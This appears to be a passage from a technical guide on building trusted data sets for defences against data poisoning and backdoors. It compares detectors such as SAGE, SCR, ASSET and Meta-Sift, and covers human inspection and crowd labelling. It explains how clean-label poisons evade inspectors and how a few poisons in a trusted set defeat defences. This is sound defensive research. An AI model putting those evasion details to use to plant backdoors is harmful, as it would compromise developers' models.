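Trusted sets in published tests range from 22 to 10,000 examples. In the table, the sizes for the frequency detector, MW-Net, MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU come from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022). The largest set is the default in *De-Pois* (2021), which treats 20 percent of the training data as trusted.

| Defence | Purpose | Trusted examples |
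|---|---|---|
| SAGE | flag poisoned pictures | 22 (CIFAR-10) |
| Frequency detector | flag pictures with triggers | 100 (CIFAR-10) |
| MW-Net | weight training examples | 100 (CIFAR-10) |
| SCR | flag poisoned pictures | 300 (CIFAR-10) |
| MNTD | find out whether a finished model has a backdoor | 1,000 (MNIST) |
| Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | remove a backdoor from a finished model | 1,000 (traffic signs) |
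| De-Pois | flag poisoned examples | 10,000 (CIFAR-10) |

Researchers chose these sizes, and they may not be the smallest that work. MW-Net is listed here with 100 trusted images, but the paper that introduced it used 1,000 on the same data set.

The gap between 22 and 10,000 examples comes mostly from how each detector uses them. SAGE does not fit a model to them. De-Pois trains one network to generate similar examples, adds these until the trusted set is as large as the training set, and trains a second network on the enlarged set. It then flags the training examples that the second network scores unusually low. If the first network has too few examples to learn from, both networks perform worse. As the trusted share fell from 5 to 0.5 percent, De-Pois's accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, averaged over three data sets.

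That average corresponds to very different numbers of examples. Half a percent is 250 pictures in CIFAR-10, about five houses in the second data set, which records house prices, and three points in the third, a small two-class problem. A small percentage of a large data set can also be many examples. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) repaired backdoored models with trusted data equal to 1 percent of CIFAR-10 (500 pictures) or 2.5 percent of ImageNet (about 32,000), losing at most 2 percent in accuracy. Counting examples, usually per class, is safer than relying on percentages.

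A detector that uses a large trusted set can still be less accurate than one that uses none. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.76 with 2,500 trusted pictures and 0.87 with 10,000. Deep k-NN, which uses no trusted pictures, reached 0.91.

### What more examples improve

Suppose a developer uses $n$ randomly chosen trusted examples to measure how often a model is right. If its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

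$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 90 percent is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and about 1 point with 1,000. With 100 examples, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

Detectors can often work with fewer trusted examples, because many use them only to estimate a rough average. The defence in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) runs on a trained model as inputs arrive, and uses clean pictures to estimate the average features of clean data. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, it stopped improving at roughly ten clean pictures. *ASSET* (2023) introduced a detector of the same name. With ten trusted pictures, one per class, it found 98.2 percent of the poisons in a simple backdoor attack. With 5,000 it found 99.5 percent, and its false positive rate fell from 1.04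 to 0.22 percent, or from about 490 false alarms to 105. So the extra pictures mainly reduced the number of sound examples reviewers would have to check. But this attack poisoned 5 percent of the data with a visible pattern, and detecting subtler attacks may take more trusted pictures.

SCR needs more because it works class by class. Yang and colleagues varied the number of trusted pictures from 3 to 50 per class. The share of poisons found levelled off at around 30, and larger sets mainly reduced false positives. They give two reasons why very small sets fail: a few pictures do not cover the variety within a class, and they give an unreliable cutoff. The formula for the cutoff makes the second problem clear. SCR flags a picture if its score exceeds the trusted pictures' average by more than

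$$t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

standard deviations, where $m$ is the number of trusted pictures in the class and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of small samples.

| Trusted pictures per class | Cutoff, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 |

With three trusted pictures, a poisoned picture must score eight standard deviations above the average to be flagged, and the standard deviation is estimated from only three numbers. The cutoff barely changes between 30 and 50 pictures, so the remaining improvement probably comes from better coverage. At 30 pictures per class, SCR needs 3,000 verified pictures for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

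Gold loss correction also depends on the number of trusted examples per class, because it estimates a separate row of the corruption matrix for each class. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on datasets of 50,000 images, with three different fractions of the images trusted. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over corruption levels.

| Data set and errors | 5% trusted | 10% trusted | 25% trusted |
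|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong label per class | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, evenly spread | 42.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong label per class | 27.1 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

A 5% trusted set has 250 pictures per class in CIFAR-10 but only 25 in CIFAR-100. Enlarging the set helps much more in CIFAR-100 if the errors are spread out. Some of that improvement comes from training on the extra trusted pictures rather than from a better matrix.

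Training directly on trusted examples takes more of them than using them to judge other examples. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) describes a weighting method similar to MW-Net and tests it on CIFAR-10 after changing 40 percent of the labels to a single class. Accuracy stopped rising beyond 100 clean pictures, and using only 15 reduced it by 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further on the clean pictures alone, did much worse with 15 and caught up only at around 1,000.

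Evidence from language models is thinner. In *DUP* (2025), backdoor detection on film-review sentences remained competitive with as few as 200 clean examples.

### Which examples to verify

A random sample can miss entire subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 2 percent of the data, 100 random examples contain none of it with probability $0.98^{100}$, or 13 percent. If seaplanes are a tenth of the aircraft in CIFAR-10, and so 1 percent of all pictures, 100 random examples will miss them 37 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of a 2 percent subgroup, a developer needs about 150 random examples, and for the same chance of including at least five, about 450.

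Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the data into groups and taking a set number from each. The obvious groups are the recorded classes. Some of those labels will turn out to be wrong when checked, so a few classes will need more examples.

Han and colleagues found that SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean pictures from CIFAR-10 when they took the same number of trusted pictures from every class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the same total at random. With the random pictures, SAGE also needed about five verified poisons, instead of two, to find most of the others. Twenty random pictures from ten equally common classes leave out at least one class 79 percent of the time. If the missing class is frogs, a clean picture of a frog may resemble a verified poison more than it resembles any trusted picture, and SAGE will discard it.

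De-Pois also became less accurate as the number of classes in its trusted set dropped from ten to five, even with 20 percent of the data trusted. The harm from an inadequate trusted set is harder to notice in defences that repair a model, because the repair can stop the attack and still lower ordinary accuracy. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that clean data equal to 1 percent of the training set cut attack success to nearly zero on every data set tested. But on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the repair also lowered ordinary accuracy from 94 to 70 percent. Using 5 percent prevented most of that loss.

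Classes are often too coarse, since a sample with 30 aircraft may still contain no seaplanes. Records such as the date, the website or the worker who supplied the label can define finer groups. Without such records, a program can group examples by their features.

Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, developed a version of this for methods that learn weights. If the product of a training example's gradient with those of the trusted examples is near zero, its weight hardly moves and the example remains unjudged. Wu and colleagues therefore look for the trusted set that maximises

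$$\sum_j \Big|\sum_i G_j \cdot G_i\Big|$$

where $G_j$ collects the gradients of training example $j$ at several points in training, and $G_i$ does the same for trusted example $i$. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they group the training examples by gradient and verify the one closest to the centre of each group. Nobody knows the true labels at this stage, so they use only the part of the gradient that does not depend on the label.

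They tested this with 60 percent of the labels wrong and a budget of 20 verified examples for MNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The table gives the test accuracy in percent. "Most uncertain" means verifying the examples the model was least sure about.

| Data set and errors | Random | Most uncertain | Group centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one wrong label per class | 85.7 | 76.4 | 94.3 |
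| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 73.6 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong label per class | 76.0 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100, evenly spread | 42.3 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong label per class | 45.3 | 44.7 | 53.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread errors, the base model reached 77.7 percent accuracy without any trusted examples, so adding 50 random ones lowered accuracy. Choosing the trusted examples well also helps to find errors. On MNIST with 80 percent of the labels wrong, weights learned from random trusted examples separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92 overall, but only 0.59 among the 1,000 images closest to the boundary between classes. With the two versions of the grouping method, the AUC for those images was 0.78 and 0.85. The version that gave higher accuracy took 2.5 hours to prepare its gradients. The other took 3 minutes and was at most about 3 points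 less accurate on every data set.

Zhang and colleagues' advice that an expert should pick doubtful cases for DUTI need not conflict with the poor results for uncertain examples, because the two choices serve different purposes. An expert who suspects that clerks mislabelled seaplanes can test this by verifying some seaplanes. A model's uncertainty isn't based on such knowledge, and the pictures it is least certain about may be blurred or odd ones that reveal little about the rest. It makes sense to spread most of the budget across the data and keep a smaller part for specific suspicions.

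Deliberate oversampling distorts any rate calculated from the trusted set. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 50,000 examples, and experts check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 20 errors among the flagged examples and 1 among the unflagged, for a raw error rate of 21 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the whole collection gives the correct estimate of $0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 2.8 percent.

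### The suspect data or another source

Trusted examples drawn from the suspect data match it automatically, and only the suspect data can supply confirmed poisons for SAGE. But an attacker may have altered some of those examples, and for some detectors a single unnoticed poison in the trusted set is enough to ruin the result. Examples from elsewhere avoid that risk but may differ from the training data in ways unrelated to errors or attacks.

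*ASSET* tests how much such differences matter. The training set was CIFAR-10 with a simple backdoor, and the trusted pictures came from four collections.

| Source of trusted pictures | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 0.81% |
| STL-10 | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 0% | 100% |

In ASSET, clean training pictures keep a low loss only if they resemble the trusted ones. With traffic signs as the trusted set, ASSET flagged every clean picture and missed every poison. In the middle rows, CIFAR-100 worked better than STL-10, even though STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 has different ones. Both CIFAR collections come from the same pool of tiny web images, so in this test the kind of image seems to have mattered more than the objects in it. Similar images of different objects would not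 help SCR, which needs trusted pictures with the same labels as the training data.

A mismatch need not be visible to do damage, as Min and colleagues found when they took good preference pairs from a different collection.

For finding accidental labelling errors, it is usually better to take the trusted examples from the suspect data, because checking an example's label is enough to make it trustworthy. People often cannot see the tampering in clean-label poisons, so for these it is safer to collect new examples through people the attacker cannot reach. The new examples should be collected in the same way as the originals, such as with the same kind of camera or from the same kind of website.

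### Setting the size

The numbers below are starting points, and they assume that the trusted examples match the training data and cover every class.

| Method | Starting size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores aimed at one known bias | 50 to 200 examples | one study of preference data |
| Learned weights | 10 per class | MNIST and CIFAR |
| Gold loss correction | 25 per class if each class has one usual wrong label, otherwise 100 or more | CIFAR |
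| SCR | 30 per class | CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet |
| SAGE | 2 clean per class and 2 to 5 poisons | CIFAR-10; missed half of the poisons on Tiny ImageNet |
| ASSET | 100 to 1,000 examples | CIFAR-10, simple attacks |
| De-Pois | 1,000 per class | CIFAR-10 |
| Measuring accuracy to within about 2 points | 1,000 random examples | the standard error |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images in balanced classes, with errors or attacks that researchers planted. Real datasets have rarer subgroups and messier mistakes, so they will often need more trusted examples. To check whether the trusted set is large enough, the developer can plant errors in the training data and run the detector twice, once with half of the trusted set and once with all of it. If the detector finds clearly more of the planted errors with the full set, or raises clearly fewer false alarms, it is worth verifying more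 examples.

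## How clean the trusted set must be, and whether inspection can make it so

A trusted set of the right size can still fail if some of its examples are bad. Its purity is the share of examples that are correct and unpoisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested how much purity matters by putting bad examples into the trusted sets of five defences. They tested MW-Net, which learns weights for training examples, on training data in which 20 percent of the labels were random errors, and the other four against BadNets, the attack from the road-sign example.

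| Defence | Bad examples in the trusted set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% (no defence) |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% (no defence) |
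| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% (no defence) |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic loss of performance with less than 1 percent poison, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. The table supports the claim only for I-BAU, because the poison level was exactly 1 percent for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3 percent for Neural Cleanse and 20 percent for MW-Net. The table also gives only one poison level for each defence, so it does not show where the decline begins.

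### Why some defences are more fragile

The frequency detector learns to tell clean pictures from artificially disturbed ones, using every trusted picture as a clean example. Since BadNets puts the same pattern on all its poisons, one poison in the trusted set probably trains the detector to treat that pattern as clean, which would explain why it did far worse than guessing. The exact figure may not be stable, however. In another test, Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 trusted pictures at random from data with 5 percent poison. Such a sample usually contains about five poisons, yet the detector still found 45 percent of the poisons, compared with 89 percent when the trusted set was pure.

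To judge whether a finished model has a backdoor, MNTD trains hundreds of small models on the trusted set, half of them with backdoors added on purpose, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. If the trusted set contains poisoned examples, the supposedly clean models may pick up a backdoor too, and MNTD would learn from backdoored models labelled as clean.

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both repair a model by adding a trigger to some of the trusted pictures and training the model to classify them correctly. Any poisons in the trusted set instead train the model to misclassify pictures with a trigger. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU adds triggers to fewer pictures than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisons can more easily outweigh them.

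MW-Net tolerated the most label errors in its trusted set. It raised accuracy by 12 points even though a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong, the same share as in the training data. MW-Net averages the gradients of many trusted examples, so random errors tend to cancel while correct labels pull the average in the same direction. Errors with a shared pattern would not cancel. If the trusted set contains seaplanes labelled "ship", MW-Net will give more weight to training examples with the same mistake.

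Far less contamination can weaken a defence that trains a model directly on the trusted examples. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) describes a method that selects a supposedly clean subset of at least 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and trains on it. Fewer than five poisoned images in that subset noticeably raised the attack success rate.

By contrast, the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still works well when the trusted set is contaminated. It checks inputs to a trained model, using the fact that clean inputs correlate more strongly with the trusted set than inputs with a trigger do. Its AUC on a CIFAR-10 backdoor was 0.984 with a clean trusted set and 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted pictures contained the backdoor's trigger. Another version's AUC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Including a different trigger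 in 1 percent of the trusted pictures made no difference.

Comparing examples is less safe when each decision rests on a few trusted pictures. In the frog example for SCR, the poisoned picture had the features (1, 2, 3), and SCR could not reproduce the 3 from the trusted frogs. If an identical poison gets into the trusted set, SCR can rebuild the picture exactly and the residual drops to zero. SAGE, which uses verified poisons as well as clean pictures, has a similar weakness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a poison recorded as clean would mislead its vote, but they did not test this. In the earlier example, the two verified poisons got 98 percent of the vote. If one of the two pictures recorded as clean in the class were an equally similar poison, that share would fall to 66 percent. If both were, it would fall to just under 50 percent, and SAGE would keep the poisoned picture.

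### What inspectors miss

The obvious way to get a pure trusted set is to have people inspect every example. To test how well this works, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 100 poisons from a different attack. Three annotators inspected each set, and each annotator saw only one. They viewed each picture with its label on a web page and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

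The annotators wrongly flagged 9 percent of the clean pictures. The last column of the table shows what share of the pictures accepted by an average annotator were poisoned, calculated from that rate and the share of poisons missed. Before inspection, 10 percent of the pictures were poisoned.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisons missed | Poison among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
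| Label only | 1 | 8% | 1.0% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 11% | 1.3% |
| Picture only (clean-label) | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

People are good at noticing wrong labels, but the pictures they accept are still not clean enough for the fragile defences. If 1.3 percent of the accepted pictures are poisoned, the chance that 100 of them are all clean is only 27 percent. If only 1 percent of the pictures were poisoned at the start and the annotators made mistakes at the same rates, about 0.12 percent of the accepted pictures would be poisoned, and that chance would rise to 89 percent.

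Inspection did almost nothing against clean-label attacks. The annotators flagged at most 14 percent of the poisons, compared with 9 percent of the clean pictures, so a flag was weak evidence that a picture was poisoned. Extra annotators would not solve this. If three people checked each picture, any of them could reject it, and their mistakes were independent, they would still miss about 64 percent of the clean-label poisons and throw out 25 percent of the clean pictures. In reality their mistakes would overlap, because a change too faint for one person to see is usually too faint for the others.

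The study used only CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say that resolution and subject matter may affect the result. A radiologist looking at a full-size scan might notice more. But clean-label attacks are designed to leave a picture that looks right, so it would be unwise to rely on this without testing it.

### Auditing the trusted set

If a share $q$ of the source data is poisoned, the chance that $n$ random examples are all clean is $(1-q)^n$.

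| Size of the trusted set | All clean, 0.1% poison in the source | All clean, 1% poison in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% |

A larger trusted set improves coverage but is more likely to contain a poisoned example. The risk is higher when the poisons are concentrated in one class. If 1 percent of a ten-class collection is poisoned and all the poisons have the same label, they make up 10 percent of that class. SCR's 30 trusted pictures from that class would then have only a 4 percent chance of all being clean.

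A developer can audit a finished trusted set by having somebody re-check a random sample of it. If $n$ re-checks find no errors, the error rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95 percent confidence. For 300 re-checks, the limit is about 1 percent. Getting it down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, which is more than most trusted sets contain, so the auditor might as well check everything.

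The formula treats the trusted set as very large. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the hypergeometric distribution instead, which accounts for how much of the set the auditor has checked. If the auditor re-checks 300 of 1,000 examples and finds nothing wrong, this gives a limit of 8 bad examples rather than 10. The audit still can't rule out the level of contamination that ruined the I-BAU defence, which was 8 poisoned examples in 1,000.

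Audits are more useful for ordinary labelling errors, where a few mistakes do less harm and the developer mainly needs to know whether a batch of labels is good enough. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a manufacturing technique for deciding whether to accept a batch without estimating its exact error rate. In the sequential version, an expert checks examples one at a time and stops once the evidence is clear. They simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with errors in 6.4 percent of its sentences. Under a plan designed to accept batches with a 1 percent error rate and reject those with 3 percent, a decision took 92 sentences on average. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803. The sample has to be random, because re-checking only the examples that an error detector picks out gives a biased estimate.

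These calculations count only the errors the auditor can see. If the auditor notices a share $d$ of the bad examples, the limit must be divided by $d$. After 300 re-checks with no errors found, the limit would be 1.1 percent for flipped labels, which annotators detected 92 percent of the time, and 7 percent for clean-label poisons, which they detected 14 percent of the time. If the auditor shares the mistaken belief that seaplanes are ships, $d$ is zero for those labels.

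### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, which Zeng and colleagues designed in response to these problems, picks a trusted set out of the suspect data automatically. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean examples does badly on poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker has labelled some cats as dogs. A model trained on the correct examples classifies those cats as cats, so its loss on the label "dog" is high. If both parts of the data contain mislabelled cats, a model trained on one part learns the same mistake and has a lower loss on the other. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the subset $B$ that maximises

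$$\sum_{z \notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B), z\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z).$$

The model with parameters $\theta^*(B)$ is trained only on $B$, and the sum is its loss on the remaining examples. A high loss shows that the two parts differ, but not which is clean. To decide which, Zeng and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the examples in each class are poisoned, and make $B$ the larger part.

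Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights in much the same way as MW-Net, but without trusted examples:

1. It trains a model on all the data for one pass, then adjusts the model and the weights together during a second pass.
2. It repeats this five times from different random starting points.
3. It crops, rotates, flips and blurs the pictures at random and calculates their weights again, because the weights of clean pictures should survive such changes better.
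4. It averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted pictures in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds. Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 pictures, and none were poisoned under any of 12 attacks, including clean-label ones. The results were just as good on traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with up to 40 percent of the pictures in the attacked class poisoned. I-BAU worked as well with these pictures as with a trusted set known to be pure. When half of the pictures were poisoned, which breaks the method's assumption, Meta-Sift still did better than random selection but no longer produced a pure set.

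Simpler methods did much worse. Zeng and colleagues also tried choosing the pictures with the lowest self-influence. When the attacker had labelled cats as dogs, only 72 of the 100 "dogs" chosen this way were correct, while random selection would have given 83. Another method used the trained model to reconstruct a typical example of each class, then chose the pictures closest to it. Against Narcissus, all 100 dogs it chose were poisoned, presumably because the trigger makes the model treat a picture as more typical of its class.

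Meta-Sift's precision falls as the developer asks it for more pictures. On the traffic signs, it could pick out about 4,000 clean examples when the attacker had flipped labels, but against Narcissus its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000. That is enough for a trusted set but not for training a good model.

The evidence that Meta-Sift can withstand an attacker who knows about it is weaker. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisons to make them look normal, in one test to a clean model and in another to Meta-Sift itself. Meta-Sift still chose 1,000 clean pictures in both tests, but the noise also disabled some of the attacks. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 100 percent to less than 10 percent, and only BadNets stayed strong in both tests. The results are therefore little evidence of how Meta-Sift would perform against a more skilful attacker, who could disguise poisons without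 losing most of their effect.

A separate test in *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found failures, this time when the developer starts from a pretrained network and trains only its last layers. When set to select 1 percent of each class, Meta-Sift let in poisons from BadNets and two other simple attacks. The paper's own method, which keeps pictures whose nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer of the network to the next, chose only clean pictures in 212 of 225 tests. The comparison favours a method designed for this setting, but it also shows that Meta-Sift's perfect record does not carry over to every way of training a model.

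Meta-Sift appeared to fail much more badly when Han and colleagues used it as a filter, removing the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures it ranked lowest. These included between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisons, or at most 21 percent. Removing 1,000 pictures at random would have caught about 10 poisons. After filtering, 15 to 60 percent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the type of attack.

This is consistent with the perfect results, because finding some clean pictures is much easier than finding all the poisons. Suppose 500 poisons are scattered evenly through the lower half of a ranking of 50,000 pictures. The top 25,000 are then all clean, but the bottom 1,000 contain only about 20 poisons, because the poisons are mixed with clean pictures that are hard for the model. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) adds that anyone who uses Meta-Sift to find poisons must know what share of the data is poisoned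 or guess a cutoff. A developer should therefore use Meta-Sift to build the trusted set and another method to detect the poisons.

Newer sifting methods use an outside model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to separate out a clean subset, then passes it to repair methods that need clean data. An attacker who can only poison the training set can't influence CLIP. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GARD* that CLIP models can have backdoors too, so the developer has to trust whoever trained the copy in use.

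### Choosing between provenance, inspection and sifting

A developer can trust an example because of where it came from, because somebody inspected it, or because an algorithm selected it. Only the first, provenance, works even if nobody notices the tampering, but it is also the hardest to arrange. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* cites the case of video from crowd workers, where guaranteeing clean data would mean monitoring how people record and upload it.

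Inspection is enough for accidental labelling errors, as long as the inspectors know more about the subject than the original labellers did. A few scattered mistakes in the trusted set do little damage to a method like MW-Net.

If an attacker may have changed labels, it makes sense to sift the data first and then have people inspect the selected examples, because the two checks rely on different signs of tampering. People catch about nine in ten examples poisoned this way.

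Against clean-label attacks, the safest source is still one that the attacker cannot reach. If no such source exists, sifting is likely to work better than inspection, but the developer should then be wary of methods that train directly on the trusted set, since even a few missed poisons can make the attack noticeably more successful. The developer can also check the trusted set itself by dividing it into several parts and testing each part with a detector that uses only the others. If most of the parts are clean, the detector has a good chance of flagging a poison.

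## Designing the labelling task and choosing crowd workers

A developer who wants to run SCR on a ten-class dataset like CIFAR-10 needs 300 verified pictures, 30 per class. Some candidates will be unusable, so it makes sense to start with 360. If five crowd workers check each one, the job takes 1,800 answers. A developer who fears poisoning should take the candidates from a source the attacker cannot reach.

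### Whether crowd workers can replace experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared experts' labels on five language tasks with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study collected ten workers' answers per item. In one task, the workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for a single expert's. But the average of four workers' ratings did as well as a typical expert's. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were not enough for fear.

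In another task, workers decided what kind of president a text referred to. Their majority vote matched the expert label on 176 of 177 examples. In the remaining example, the expert label for "the Egyptian president" was head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

These tasks need only ordinary reading skills. Pooling workers' answers cannot supply knowledge that none of them has. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels when the categories are closely related. Crowd workers are therefore a reasonable choice for labelling images of frogs and trucks, but not chest X-rays.

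### Errors in published test sets

A quicker option is to take 300 examples from a published test set, but these sets can contain wrong labels, even though researchers usually treat the labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test sets of ten widely used data sets. They flagged likely errors with Confident Learning, then showed flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. By this standard, an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels across the ten test sets were wrong. The table shows four of the image test sets.

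| Test set | Examples flagged | Labels judged wrong | Share of the test set | Majority for the label the algorithm suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

Some of these labels are not clearly wrong, since the workers reached no majority in 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 cases. The counts also miss errors, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

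Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to re-examine all 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The annotators found about 12 percent of the labels wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of photographs that show nothing from any of the classes. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would have about 36 wrong labels, compared with one or two in 300 from the CIFAR-10 test set.

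### Asking for a label or showing one

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name, showed workers the results and asked which photographs contained that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked workers the same question about 10,000 of the photographs, testing several possible labels for each. For nearly 40 percent of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Some photographs contain several objects, but workers also often accepted many labels for a single object.

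Tsipras and colleagues call the question somewhat leading. A person who sees a terrier and is asked whether it is a Scotch terrier will tend to say yes, especially if they don't know that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. When workers instead chose the main object from a list, they settled on substantially fewer labels. Workers are probably less inclined to agree with a wrong label when the classes are very different, since the professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study caught 92 percent of flipped CIFAR-10 labels even though they could see the recorded label.

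Asking workers "What is in this picture?" without suggesting an answer avoids biasing them towards a suggested label, but somebody then has to decide whether "toad" counts as "frog". With ten classes, the simplest solution is to hide the recorded label and let workers choose from the full list of classes, shown in random order. The developer can then compare their choices with the recorded label.

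Workers can't search a list of 1,000 classes for every picture, so Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, combined the original label with suggestions from six image models, for an average of 7.4 candidates per photograph. Five workers assessed each photograph, seeing up to eight candidates at once. They answered "yes" or "no" to each candidate only if they were 95 percent sure, and "maybe" otherwise. On 256 photographs that five computer vision experts had also labelled, the candidate lists included 97 percent of the experts' labels. Of the labels kept by a simple majority vote among the workers, 91 percent were correct, but the vote kept only 72 percent of the experts' labels.

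To save work, Beyer and colleagues did not recheck the 25,111 photographs for which every model predicted the original label. A developer building a trusted set should not take this shortcut, because if every seaplane in the training data is labelled "ship", the models will predict "ship" too, and the errors will not be rechecked.

### Instructions and a pilot round

Small differences in the instructions can change the labels considerably. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every visible object. The annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then limited the task to objects that a person notices on first viewing. They still found several classes in 33.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 11.0 to 21.6 percent in four earlier relabelling projects, and attribute the difference to their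 original instruction. Although they had studied ImageNet's known problems beforehand, they had to add rules midway for cases such as toy guns and faces in mirrors.

Workers can also answer a different question from the one the developer meant. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) asked workers how long a person would stay in the city where they had posted a tweet. One tweet was about buying supplies for a church's holiday Bible school. The workers answered less than a day, which is plausible for time spent at the church but not for time spent in the city. A borderline example in the instructions, with the right answer and the reason for it, might have prevented this.

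A pilot round can expose such problems before they affect all 360 pictures. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend that the project's own staff label a small batch first, and that the kind of workers who will do the main job label it next. The batch should contain as many difficult cases as possible. For the ten-class collection, it might be enough to use 30 pictures, including toy trucks, blurred cats and a seaplane on water. Klie and colleagues also reviewed papers that introduced text data sets, and only 22 percent of those with human annotators mentioned a pilot. They rated quality management as subpar in about 30 percent, though one person did all the rating.

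The answer form should let workers say that a picture shows more than one of the classes, none of them, or something they cannot identify. Without these options, workers have to guess, and their guesses can't be told apart from confident answers. Volkov and colleagues kept "Not sure" separate from "None of ImageNet classes", so doubtful pictures went to a second review instead of being discarded.

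### Recruiting and paying workers

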